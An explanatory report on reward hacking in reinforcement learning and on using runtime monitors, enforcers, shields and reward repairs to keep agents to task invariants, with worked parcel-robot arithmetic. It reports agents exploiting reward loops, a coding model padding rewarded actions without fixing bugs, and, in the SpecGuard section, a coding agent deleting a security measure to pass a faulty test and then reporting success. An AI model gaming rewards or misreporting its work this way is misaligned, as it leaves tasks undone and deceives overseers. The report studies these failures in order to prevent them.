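# Enforcing at runtime the task rules that a reinforcement learning agent's reward leaves out

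## What the reward says and what the task requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The environment is everything the agent acts on. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, computed with a formula that a designer wrote in advance. In the standard set-up, the agent has no other information about what the designer wants.

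Runtime enforcement comes from outside reinforcement learning, from work on checking software while it runs. An enforcer intercepts a program's actions and blocks or replaces any that would break a stated rule. Engineers put enforcers around learning agents because rewards are easy to get slightly wrong, and a good learner tends to exploit the errors. In a typical case, an agent earns points for a piece of work, undoes the work, and earns the points again.

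### States, actions and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which parcels lie on a shelf and which on the floor. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. After each action, the environment passes to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which may be positive, zero or negative. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards it receives.

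What the agent tries to maximise is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, the second reward is multiplied by 0.9 and the third by 0.81. If γ is near 0, the agent's choices depend on little beyond the next reward, while an agent with γ near 1 will give up a small reward now for a larger one much later. When γ is exactly 1, every reward counts in full and the sum can grow without limit if the run never ends, so designers of endless tasks normally keep γ below 1. If outcomes depend on chance, the agent tries to maximize its average return.

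Such a set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩, where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R gives the reward for moving from one state to another by a particular action, and γ is the discount factor.

The Markov assumption is that the future depends only on the present state, so the state has to include anything in the past that makes a difference. Leaving something out can create a loophole. Suppose the state records only where the parcels are. A robot that puts a parcel on a shelf and takes it down again is back in its starting state, and it earns the same reward for shelving the parcel a second time.

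### Goals and invariants

A designer has to express everything they want in the reward function R as one number per step, and designers leave things out. The result is usually called reward hacking, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Its examples include a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the job, and a drone that collects its coverage reward by hovering near users while it drains its battery to a dangerous level. In both cases the reward rises during training, which is why the same text recommends logging measures of the real task separately from the reward.

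A cleaning machine has been the standard example of the gap between reward and task for decades. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. They added that the real goal is to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing the dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional office cleaning robot that might create work on purpose to earn more reward.

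*Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) gives a two-stage example of a cleaning robot. The designer first rewards the robot for seeing no mess, and the robot may learn to disable its own vision. The designer then changes the reward so that the robot earns it only by cleaning something. This sensible correction closes the first loophole but opens another, because the robot may now learn to keep making messes so that it can earn rewards for cleaning them.

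These three works describe thought experiments, and none reports a real robot that behaved this way. The examples are persuasive because, under the reward as written, a robot scores higher by making a mess and cleaning it up than by keeping a clean floor clean.

Continuing to correct the reward is sometimes the right thing to do. As an alternative, Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi proposed sorting a system's requirements into goals, which the agent should achieve and which the reward conveys, and invariants, which the system must respect whatever it is trying to achieve. In their example of a self-driving car, the goals include staying in the middle of the lane, driving at the desired speed and avoiding obstacles. The invariants include keeping a certain distance from other vehicles, staying on the road and not crashing.

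"Avoid obstacles" is on one list and "do not crash" is on the other, though they look like nearly the same requirement. The lists differ in how the system treats a requirement, and evidently not in subject matter. Rewards add up, so a bad step can be offset by enough reward elsewhere. If driving off the road loses 10 points and the shortcut gains 11, the agent earns more reward by leaving the road. An invariant is not part of the sum, so no amount of reward can make up for violating it.

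For a task such as cleaning or shelving, then, a task invariant is a condition that must hold throughout a run, however much reward the agent could gain by breaking it. (Mallozzi and his co-authors use "invariant" more loosely. One of their examples is that a car signalling left has to make the turn sooner or later, which is a promise about the future and a harder thing to enforce.)

Other researchers have drawn a similar distinction. Amodei and colleagues suspected that designers who formalise "perform task X" often mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules of conduct for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients through diet and exercise programmes. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising,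 the robot waits a minute before showing the next exercise, or offers encouragement if the patient has done too few repetitions. The rules govern how the robot responds to particular situations, while separate software defines its overall mission, so the hospital's engineers could change either without changing the other.

Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi did not write an invariant for their cleaning robot, but one candidate is that the robot never makes a mess. With that rule enforced, the designer can keep rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans, because the only messes left to clean are ones it didn't make. The rule has to concern the robot's own actions, because the robot would break a rule like "the floor never gets dirtier" whenever someone else dropped food. Stopping the robot from disabling its vision would take a separate rule. The no-mess rule also gives the robot no reason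 to clean, since a robot that stands still all day satisfies it. The reward still has to provide that reason.

### Watching, judging and intervening

Proving before an agent runs that its policy never breaks an invariant is possible in principle but often infeasible. Cassar (2018) explains in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* that the number of situations to examine explodes as a system grows, and verification becomes exponentially harder. Mallozzi and colleagues add that when the policy is a neural network, a person cannot read the rules it has learned from its weights. Checking at run time is less demanding because it covers only the run in progress.

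Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguish three activities with similar names. Monitoring in the narrow sense collects data about a run and may do simple computation on it, such as taking an average. Runtime verification compares the run with a stated property and detects violations. Runtime enforcement prevents the system from violating the property. They note that researchers usually call all three "runtime verification", and they use "monitor" for any program that does one of them. This report uses "monitor" more narrowly, for a program that follows a run and reports whether a stated rule is kept or broken. An enforcer does the same but also intervenes.

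*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic in front. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead. It starts 95 metres behind, at 10 metres per second, and the vehicle ahead holds a steady 50 kilometres per hour, or about 13.9 metres per second. A faulty controller commands acceleration at seconds 1, 2 and 3, a constant speed at second 6, and acceleration again at second 9. If the car follows these commands, the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. A monitor would correctly report the breach, but too late to prevent it.

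Their enforcer intervenes four times on the same sequence of commands:

- It holds back the first acceleration for 0.29 seconds, until the gap has opened to the 100 metres that its model of the car requires for speeding up.
- At 5.22 seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 100 metres again, it inserts a command to hold the speed constant.
- At 9 seconds, with the gap at about 79 metres, it drops the order to accelerate.
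- At about 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to slow down.

At the third intervention, the car's gap was still nearly eight times the forbidden distance, so the enforcer was clearly acting before a breach occurred. To predict breaches, it needs some model of how the world responds to an action. A monitor doesn't need such a model because it only has to recognise a breach when it happens.

Cassar describes an intermediate option called runtime adaptation, in which a program lets the violation occur and then changes something about the system to limit the damage or make a repetition less likely. This is good enough for many business systems. It is a poor fit when the violation itself earns the reward, because the agent may have collected that reward before the program responds.

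The best-known kind of enforcer in reinforcement learning is the shield, which allows an action only if the rule can still be kept afterward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the method, stresses that a shield's specification is independent of the agent's learning objective. Shielding therefore builds the separation of goals from invariants into the system.

### Two parcels and a shelf

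A small example makes it possible to follow all this with numbers. A robot has to put two parcels, A and B, on a shelf. Both start on the floor. At each step the robot takes one action, and its designer has written this reward:

| Action | Effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Place a parcel | Moves one parcel from the floor to the shelf | +1 |
| Remove a parcel | Moves one parcel from the shelf to the floor | 0 |
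| Wait | Changes nothing | 0 |
| Finish with both parcels on the shelf | Ends the run | +5 |
| Finish with fewer | Ends the run | 0 |

This is a very small Markov decision process with five states: nothing on the shelf, A alone, B alone, both, and a final state for when the run is over. Each action always has the effect shown in the table. A run continues until the robot chooses to finish.

The designer intended the robot to place A, place B, and then finish, and added the +1 rewards to guide the robot toward this sequence. With only the +5, a robot that starts by acting at random would receive nothing until it happened to shelve both parcels and then finish, so it might take a long time to learn anything.

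The robot can also collect rewards by repeatedly placing and removing A. Each placement earns another +1, and removals carry no penalty. Each removal returns the robot to its starting state, so the reward for the next placement cannot depend on how many came before. The +5 does not prevent this, because it depends only on what is on the shelf when the robot finishes. Whether the robot does better by repeating this cycle than by finishing depends on the discount factor.

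The requirement missing from the table is that a shelved parcel stays shelved. Nobody wrote it down, because it is obvious to people. It is an invariant in the sense above, since it should hold from the first step to the last, and the intended run already satisfies it.

A program needs labels to check such a rule. A label is a true-or-false statement about the world, such as "parcel A is shelved", which software computes from the robot's observations. The rule is that once either parcel's label becomes true, it must stay true until the run ends. The program can't verify the labels, so if the camera mistakes an empty shelf for a full one, the program will give the wrong answer even if it checks the rule correctly.

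If a run begins with place A, remove A, place A, plain monitoring would log two placements of the same parcel and leave anyone reading the log to work out why. Runtime verification would report at the second step that the robot had broken the rule. Runtime enforcement would replace the second action with another, such as waiting, before it happened, so A would still be on the shelf when the robot chose its third action. The robot could then place B and finish. It could also wait forever without breaking the rule, and the design discourages this only through the +1 still available for placing B and the +5 for finishing.

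## Finding the loops that a reward pays for

The parcel robot's cycle of placing and removing is a reward loop, meaning a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state and still collects net reward. A designer can look for such loops on paper, before training anything:

1. List every transition that pays a positive reward.
2. For each one, look for a way back to the state where it began.
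3. Add up the discounted reward around the whole cycle, including any costs on the way back.
4. Compare the value of going round forever with the value of finishing from the same state.

The last step needs a formula. Suppose one lap takes k steps, and its rewards, discounted back to the start of the lap, add up to C. The next lap earns the same amount k steps later, so it is worth γᵏC at the start, and the one after that γ²ᵏC. Going round forever is therefore worth

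C + γᵏC + γ²ᵏC + … = C / (1 − γᵏ)

If finishing from the same state is worth V, the loop is the better choice when C / (1 − γᵏ) is greater than V. This is the same as C > (1 − γᵏ)V, which is easier to interpret. The left side is what a lap earns, and the right side is what the agent loses by finishing k steps later. After one lap the agent faces exactly the same choice again, so if the first lap is worth making, every later lap is too. The best policy either stays out of the loop or never leaves it. (A time limit changes this. An agent that can see the clock may loop until just before the end and then finish.)

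### The arithmetic for two parcels

Five transitions in the parcel example give a reward. Four are placements, since the robot can place either parcel on an empty shelf or beside the other parcel. The fifth is finishing with both parcels on the shelf. The robot cannot go back after finishing, but it can undo each placement in one step without a penalty.

The robot's most important choice comes when both parcels are on the shelf, because it can then finish at once for a reward of 5. It can instead do a lap, removing a parcel for 0 and then putting it back for 1. The reward of 1 comes one step later, so C is γ, and k is 2. Repeating the lap forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²), compared with 5 for finishing.

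| Discount factor γ | Cycling forever once both are shelved | Finishing once both are shelved | Return from the start: place, place, finish | Return from the start: place, place, cycle forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.74 | 5 | 5.95 | 5.74 |
| 0.95 | 9.74 | 5 | 6.46 | 10.74 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 5 | 6.89 | 50.75 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best policy is the one the designer intended, but at 0.95 the robot earns far more reward by never finishing. The two choices give equal return when γ/(1 − γ²) = 5, or 5γ² + γ − 5 = 0, whose positive solution is about 0.905.

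So the reward is only just safe at a discount factor of 0.9. One lap followed by finishing is worth 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95, against 5 for finishing immediately, a difference of 1%. A designer who trained the robot at 0.9 would see it shelve two parcels and stop, and couldn't tell from its behaviour how close the reward was to failing. If a colleague later raised the discount factor to make the robot plan further ahead, a robot trained with the same reward table would never finish.

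Short test runs can hide the loop in a similar way. At 0.95, a robot that shelves both parcels and then cycles has collected a reward of 4.91 after ten steps, which is less than the 6.46 for doing the task as intended. Its total is higher from step 18, so anyone who compared the two policies over only ten steps would wrongly conclude that the reward doesn't favor cycling.

The calculation finds the best policy under the reward, but a real learner may not find it. The learner might settle on finishing the task before it ever tries removing a parcel. Even then, more training or exploration could lead it to the loop.

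Most real environments are too large to list in full, but the designer can start from the rewards, which are usually few, and ask what would have to happen before the agent could earn each one again. If chance plays a part, C and V become averages, and a way back to the reward still counts even if it works only some of the time.

### A bicycle, a football and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. "Shaping" means adding rewards for intermediate progress, like the +1 for each parcel. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it was heading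 towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

Randløv and Alstrøm's own account puts the circles around the start, but retellings sometimes put them elsewhere. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), for example, describes small circles that earned reward for moving near the goal. The difference has some practical importance because the agent didn't need to get anywhere near the goal to earn reward from the loop.

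Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle to a few states in a row. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Klassen's example has no discounting, so the agent can collect more than any fixed final reward by going back and forth. With discounting, a step back and a step forward from the state next to the goal are worth 2γ − 1, and by the formula above, repeating them forever beats the 100 only when γ is above about 0.995. A large final reward can therefore hide a loop from almost every test without removing it.

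The football case resembles the parcels even more closely. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer whose designers want it to score goals and add a reward for getting the ball. The agent "vibrates", touching the ball over and over, and never tries to score. The loop has two states, touching and not touching. The case is well known but less well documented. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* reports that a robot learned to do this and credits a 1999 paper, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* says only that an agent might learn it.

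That 1999 paper is Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which traced several well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that lack the mathematical form called potential-based shaping. Parr gives the intuition as a rule for checking bonuses. When later rewards count in full, the bonuses around any cycle should add up to zero. The parcel bonuses fail this check because placing and then removing a parcel earns a total of +1.

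*MOVEMO*, by Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, describes a similar case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. A human player understands that the aim is to finish quickly while picking up points on the way. A learning agent kept hitting targets along the course and never finished the race, because this gave it a higher score. The designers had used the game's score as the reward without adding any bonus of their own, so the game's own scoring rewarded the loop.

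### Spotting a loop from the results

Designers now sometimes ask a language model to write the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a task description and had it write a short program that added bonuses to the task's own reward. A separate agent then trained on the combined reward. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Without bonuses, it succeeded in 2.3% of runs.

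One of the generated programs paid 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles. It accumulated a high reward and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this failure reward flooding: rewards that arrive at every step swamp the reward for completing the task. A bonus of 0.02 looks negligible, but at their discount factor of 0.99 an endless stream of such bonuses is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, a hundred times the single payment. (An agent walking in circles gets somewhat less, because it earns nothing while it turns.)

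Another program for the same task gave a one-time reward of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. Those rewards were harmless, but the program also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. In a short trial, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. After three rounds of revision, the per-step reward was gone and the success rate reached 99%. The revisions also changed several other parts of the program, so the improvement can't all be due to removing that reward.

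To catch flooding automatically, Wang and colleagues ran 500 practice episodes with each new reward. If the average reward per episode was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the language model received a warning of possible reward hacking and rewrote the program. At 0.02 per step forward, 26 steps are enough to exceed the reward threshold. The test requires a measure of success that is separate from the reward.

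With a discount factor of 0.95, the fully trained parcel robot cycles forever, earning a high reward without completing a run, and the test flags it. At 0.9 the robot finishes every time, so the test finds nothing, although the loop is still in the reward table. The test also misses an agent that goes round the loop several times and then finishes, because its success rate is perfect. Adding up the rewards in each cycle by hand would reveal the loop in all of these cases, but unlike the test on results, it requires a list of what can follow what.

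It also raises false alarms. An agent that is learning properly may go through a stage in which it often collects the bonuses for early steps but still rarely completes the task. A warning then leads the language model to rewrite a reward that was working. When Wang and colleagues switched the test off, average success rose from 71% to 100% on a second grid task, KeyCorridor, and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey-8×8.

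Those figures come from three training runs each, and KeyCorridor results vary a great deal. In the same experiment, the researchers removed a different check that could never have been triggered in such short trials. This should have changed nothing, but success on KeyCorridor fell by 53 points, from 71% to 18%, so the 29-point rise is weak evidence.

The false alarms are much clearer in simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success. The software therefore recorded a success rate of zero every time, while the average reward was around 2,000. The warning appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts from the reward. On the one-legged Hopper, the procedure ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues then turned the test off for such tasks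 and checked instead whether returns were falling or had stopped rising. This ended the false warnings but did not reliably improve the results.

No single cut-off for average reward suited both grid tasks. When it rose from 0.3 to 1.0, results improved on DoorKey-8×8 (80% to 98.6%) and worsened on KeyCorridor (74% to 48.2%), again with wide variation between runs. Wang and colleagues call the test a heuristic, not a proof of reward hacking, and it seems right to use it that way. An alarm is a reason to watch some recorded runs and check whether the agent is repeating a loop.

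Language models can also learn to repeat rewarded actions without completing the task when they are trained by reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding model that almost never fixed the bugs it was given, so a reward for success alone gave it almost nothing to learn from. Its trainers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. The model learned to make more edits and run more tests, but it didn't fix anything. It could repeat all of these actions without limit, so listing what earns a reward, the first step of the procedure, would have given the trainers reason to suspect a loop.

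### How a penalty can pay for undoing work

An agent can also have a reason to undo finished work when nothing pays it to do the work twice. The incentive comes from a kind of safety measure. Designers worry that an agent will cause damage they forgot to mention, such as breaking a vase that stands in its way, so they add a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

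reward for the task − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One natural baseline is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small grid world with a vase on a conveyor belt, in a run of 20 steps. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty at every step until the vase breaks. The agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

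On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is offsetting, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents with the inaction baseline averaged 0 over 20 training runs under two of the distance measures. The researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the best one, so poor tuning does not explain the result.

Suppose the designer of the parcel task has closed the original loop by rewarding each parcel only once, and then adds a penalty of 0.1 per step for each parcel that is not where it would have been if the robot had stood still. The run continues for 20 steps after both parcels are on the shelf. Ignoring discounting, leaving them there adds up to a penalty of 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4. Taking them down in the first two steps reduces the penalty to 0.1, for the one parcel still on the shelf after the first step. The robot therefore earns more if it shelves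 the parcels, collects its reward and puts them back on the floor than if it leaves them on the shelf. A search for cycles with a positive reward would miss this, because removing the parcels earns no reward and only avoids a penalty.

Offsetting depends on which changes the penalty covers. Some versions penalised only changes that the agent could not reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and gained nothing by putting the vase back. The versions that penalised any difference from the inaction baseline, in either direction, all led to offsetting.

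Changing the baseline also helps. The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and undoing the change later doesn't cancel the penalty. All the penalties with this baseline did well in the vase world. But the comparison has to look ahead, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing more.

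The simplest alternative is to compare the world with its state at the start of the run. That worked with the vase but caused a problem in another grid world, where a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three distance measures, the agent took the dish off the belt because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. The stepwise baseline also avoided this, but its penalty can fail to discourage damage. For example, if an agent driving on a winding road would crash by doing nothing, the penalty does not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car, which would have crashed anyway.

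*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses when offsetting, or undoing a change, is desirable, and notes an earlier argument that it is desirable in many cases. An agent that opens a door to fetch something should probably close it afterwards. The agent in the vase world, however, undoes what it was supposed to achieve. A general measure of change can't distinguish these cases unless someone specifies which changes are the task.

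### Checking the reward before training

Software can do part of this search. In MoVEMo, the system behind the CoastRunners account above, the designer draws the reward as a set of state machines, diagrams of states with rules for moving between them and a reward attached to each state. The designer also writes properties that the reward should have. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, then checks whether these properties hold. If one fails, the checker outputs the sequence of events that led to the failure, and the designer corrects the reward and runs the check again. Once all the properties hold, MoVEMo translates the diagrams into a monitor that runs beside the learning agent and gives it the rewards.

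Mallozzi and colleagues tried this with a simulated racing car. Their reward model had six state machines with 21 states in total, covering goals such as staying in the middle of the road, keeping to 100 kilometres per hour and avoiding damage. On an empty track, the agent learned to complete 20 laps in an average of 146 episodes, compared with 303 under an existing reward formula, and it spent 84% of its time in the centre of the road, compared with 61%. With other cars on the track, it also learned faster but was stuck more often (37% of the time versus 30%). The new reward contained more guidance than the old one, so these results do not show how much the checking contributed. The researchers report that the checking helped them fix mistakes in their reward functions.

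The two properties they print concern the sign of the reward. One requires a negative speed reward when the car is more than 10 kilometres per hour below its target on a straight road. The other requires a positive total reward when the car is undamaged, in the centre and close to its target speed. Neither would detect a loop like the one in the parcel example, where the reward for each placement has the right sign and the problem is that the agent collects it repeatedly.

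A model checker could find the parcel loop if the designer added a counter for the reward given for parcel A and required that it never exceed 1. The checker would return the counterexample "place A, remove A, place A". This check needs a model of what the robot's actions do, including that a removed parcel can go back on the shelf. For the racing car, Mallozzi and colleagues let the sensor readings take any value within a range, which is enough for checking signs but doesn't specify which events can follow which.

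Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for coding tasks with a different fault, where a test contradicts the task's written description. The agent has to pass the tests to succeed, so no honest solution can succeed, and agents tend to cheat instead of reporting the contradiction. In one example, the description asked an agent to keep a security measure, but a faulty test could not pass with it in place. The agent deleted the measure and reported that all tests passed.

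SpecGuard searches for such contradictions before the coding agent starts. It uses three agents that run on the same language model. One translates the description into a precise specification without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and the third connects the two translations. SpecGuard then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

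Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 coding tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. Depending on the language model, it detected up to 72.8% of the contradictions and proved up to 51.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly cleared 8.1% of the broken tasks, while the same model cleared 39.8% when asked only to judge whether each task was consistent. However, SpecGuard was undecided more often than the simple judgement, reaching no conclusion on about 35% of the broken tasks, and it wrongly flagged 6.0% of the sound tasks, compared with 2.3%. Of 22 real contradictions from public software projects, SpecGuard identified nine and proved eight of those. It cleared one task and was undecided about the other twelve.

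A proof guarantees only that the two translations conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 of the translations used in successful proofs and judged 52 faithful to the original task, two weak and six spurious. Most of the wrong verdicts they examined came from the step that connects the description to the tests, and none came from the proof-checking.

SpecGuard would also pass the parcel task, because the task's description and reward do not contradict each other. A robot that places both parcels and finishes does what the designer wants and receives the full +5. The fault is that the robot can also earn reward in a second way, which a check for whether an honest solution can succeed would not search for.

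## Choosing between a repaired reward and an enforced rule

Once a designer has found a loop, the obvious response is to correct the reward so that the agent no longer gains by repeating it. It makes sense to try this first, because a correct reward changes what the agent tries to do, so no second program has to run beside the agent and override its actions. Other methods for safe learning give the agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep below a limit. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) favours improving the reward instead, because a cost function can be as hard to write as a reward function. This fits the "reward hypothesis", the view that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

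Unlike a repaired reward, an enforced rule leaves in place the agent's incentive to do what the rule forbids. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes norm avoidance, in which agents trained to respect norms learn to get around them, much as other agents exploit a reward. A parcel robot that still earns +1 for every repeat placement has a reason to get parcels off the shelf in ways the rule doesn't cover, such as bumping the shelf, so it can place them again. Repairing the reward so that repeats earn nothing removes that reason.

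### What a reward without memory can express

The reward in the parcel table is Markovian, or memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A first placement of A and a repeat are the same transition, so they get the same reward whatever values the table uses.

A memoryless reward can still make the robot behave well. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a task consists of one desired policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some memoryless reward makes that policy optimal. In the parcel task, the designer could delete the +1 rewards and keep the +5. The best policy at every discount factor is then to place, place and finish, but the robot loses the early guidance that the +1 rewards gave it.

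A reward cannot always express a task that is more than a single policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that three kinds of task each include some that no memoryless reward can express: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible runs. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so using the same action everywhere, which the task forbids, is optimal too. The same problem arises when an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must always move in that direction.

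Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also provide an algorithm that takes a full description of a finite environment and a task, and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It solves a set of linear inequalities that require the acceptable policies to earn more than the others. The algorithm needs the description of the environment because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

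Skalse and Abate's own results apply more closely to invariants. They studied tasks with several rewards, including maximising one reward provided another reaches a threshold, and strict priorities, where a second reward matters only between policies that tie on the first. An invariant is a strict priority because keeping the rule comes before earning reward. They proved that a single memoryless reward can reproduce the ranking of policies for such a task only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the rewards. Strict priorities cannot be expressed this way, except in trivial cases, because a weighted sum always allows some trade between earning reward and keeping the rule.

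The full ranking matters because learners often settle for a policy that isn't the best. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 0.5 for each removal and the discount factor is 0.95. Once both parcels are on the shelf, finishing is the best choice and is worth 5. Cycling forever is worth (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.95²), or about 4.62, and waiting forever is worth 0. A robot that has not yet discovered the reward for finishing will therefore learn to cycle, even though cycling breaks the rule and waiting does not.

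### Charging for removal

A charge like this is the simplest repair. If each removal costs c, a lap of removing and replacing a parcel earns γ − c, discounted to the start of the lap. Finishing beats cycling forever when

(γ − c) / (1 − γ²) < 5, which is the same as c > γ − 5(1 − γ²).

The charge has to exceed 0.46 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.89 at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.9, the robot needs no charge. If a designer sets the charge at 0.5 for a discount factor of 0.95 and a colleague later raises the factor to 0.99, cycling becomes worth about 24.6 and the robot stops finishing. Changing the +5 would also move the threshold.

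A penalty of 1, equal to the reward for placing a parcel, is much safer. A lap then earns γ − 1, which is negative whenever the discount factor γ is below 1, so the designer can change γ or the final reward without making the loop rewarding again. The penalty still has to increase with the placement reward. If the placement reward doubles to 2 and the penalty stays at 1, a lap at γ = 0.95 earns 0.9 and cycling is worth about 9.2.

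Setting an enormous charge to be safe has its own cost. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small grid world, where the agent's chosen move gave way to a random one a quarter of the time. Larger penalties made learning slower, while penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behaviour. They therefore looked for the smallest penalty that is always enough, and derived this size for it:

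(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

D, the diameter, is the longest time the agent can be expected to take to end a run, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions have certain effects and approaches 0 as chance takes over, so the necessary penalty can become very large. (The formula applies to tasks without discounting in which an unsafe state ends the run, so it can't be used directly for the parcels.)

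One example shows why the size of the environment matters. Each step reduces the reward by 1, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for the unsafe state is also 1, the agent enters it to save a step. It goes to the goal only if the penalty is greater than 2.

Calculating D and C exactly requires examining every policy, which is impractical in a large environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had the agent estimate the penalty as it learned, from the gap between the highest and lowest values it had assigned to any state. The designer then doesn't have to tune the penalty, but the agent receives it only when it enters an unsafe state. When the agent's actions have random outcomes, the penalty may start too low and rise a little with each accident.

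### Potential-based shaping

Instead of balancing one payment against another, the designer can choose bonuses that cancel around every loop. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper gives the general form. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to completing the task. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

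F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that adding F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof is short. Over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens with every later state until only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

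Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal values. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

If a run stops after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) may be large, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* explains that setting the potential to zero at the end of the run fixes this.

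For the parcels, a natural potential is the number of parcels on the shelf, dropping to zero when the run ends. The designer deletes the +1 rewards and uses the shaping rewards instead. At a discount factor of 0.95 they are:

| Action | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first parcel | 0.95 × 1 − 0 | +0.95 |
| Place the second parcel | 0.95 × 2 − 1 | +0.90 |
| Remove one of two parcels | 0.95 × 1 − 2 | −1.05 |
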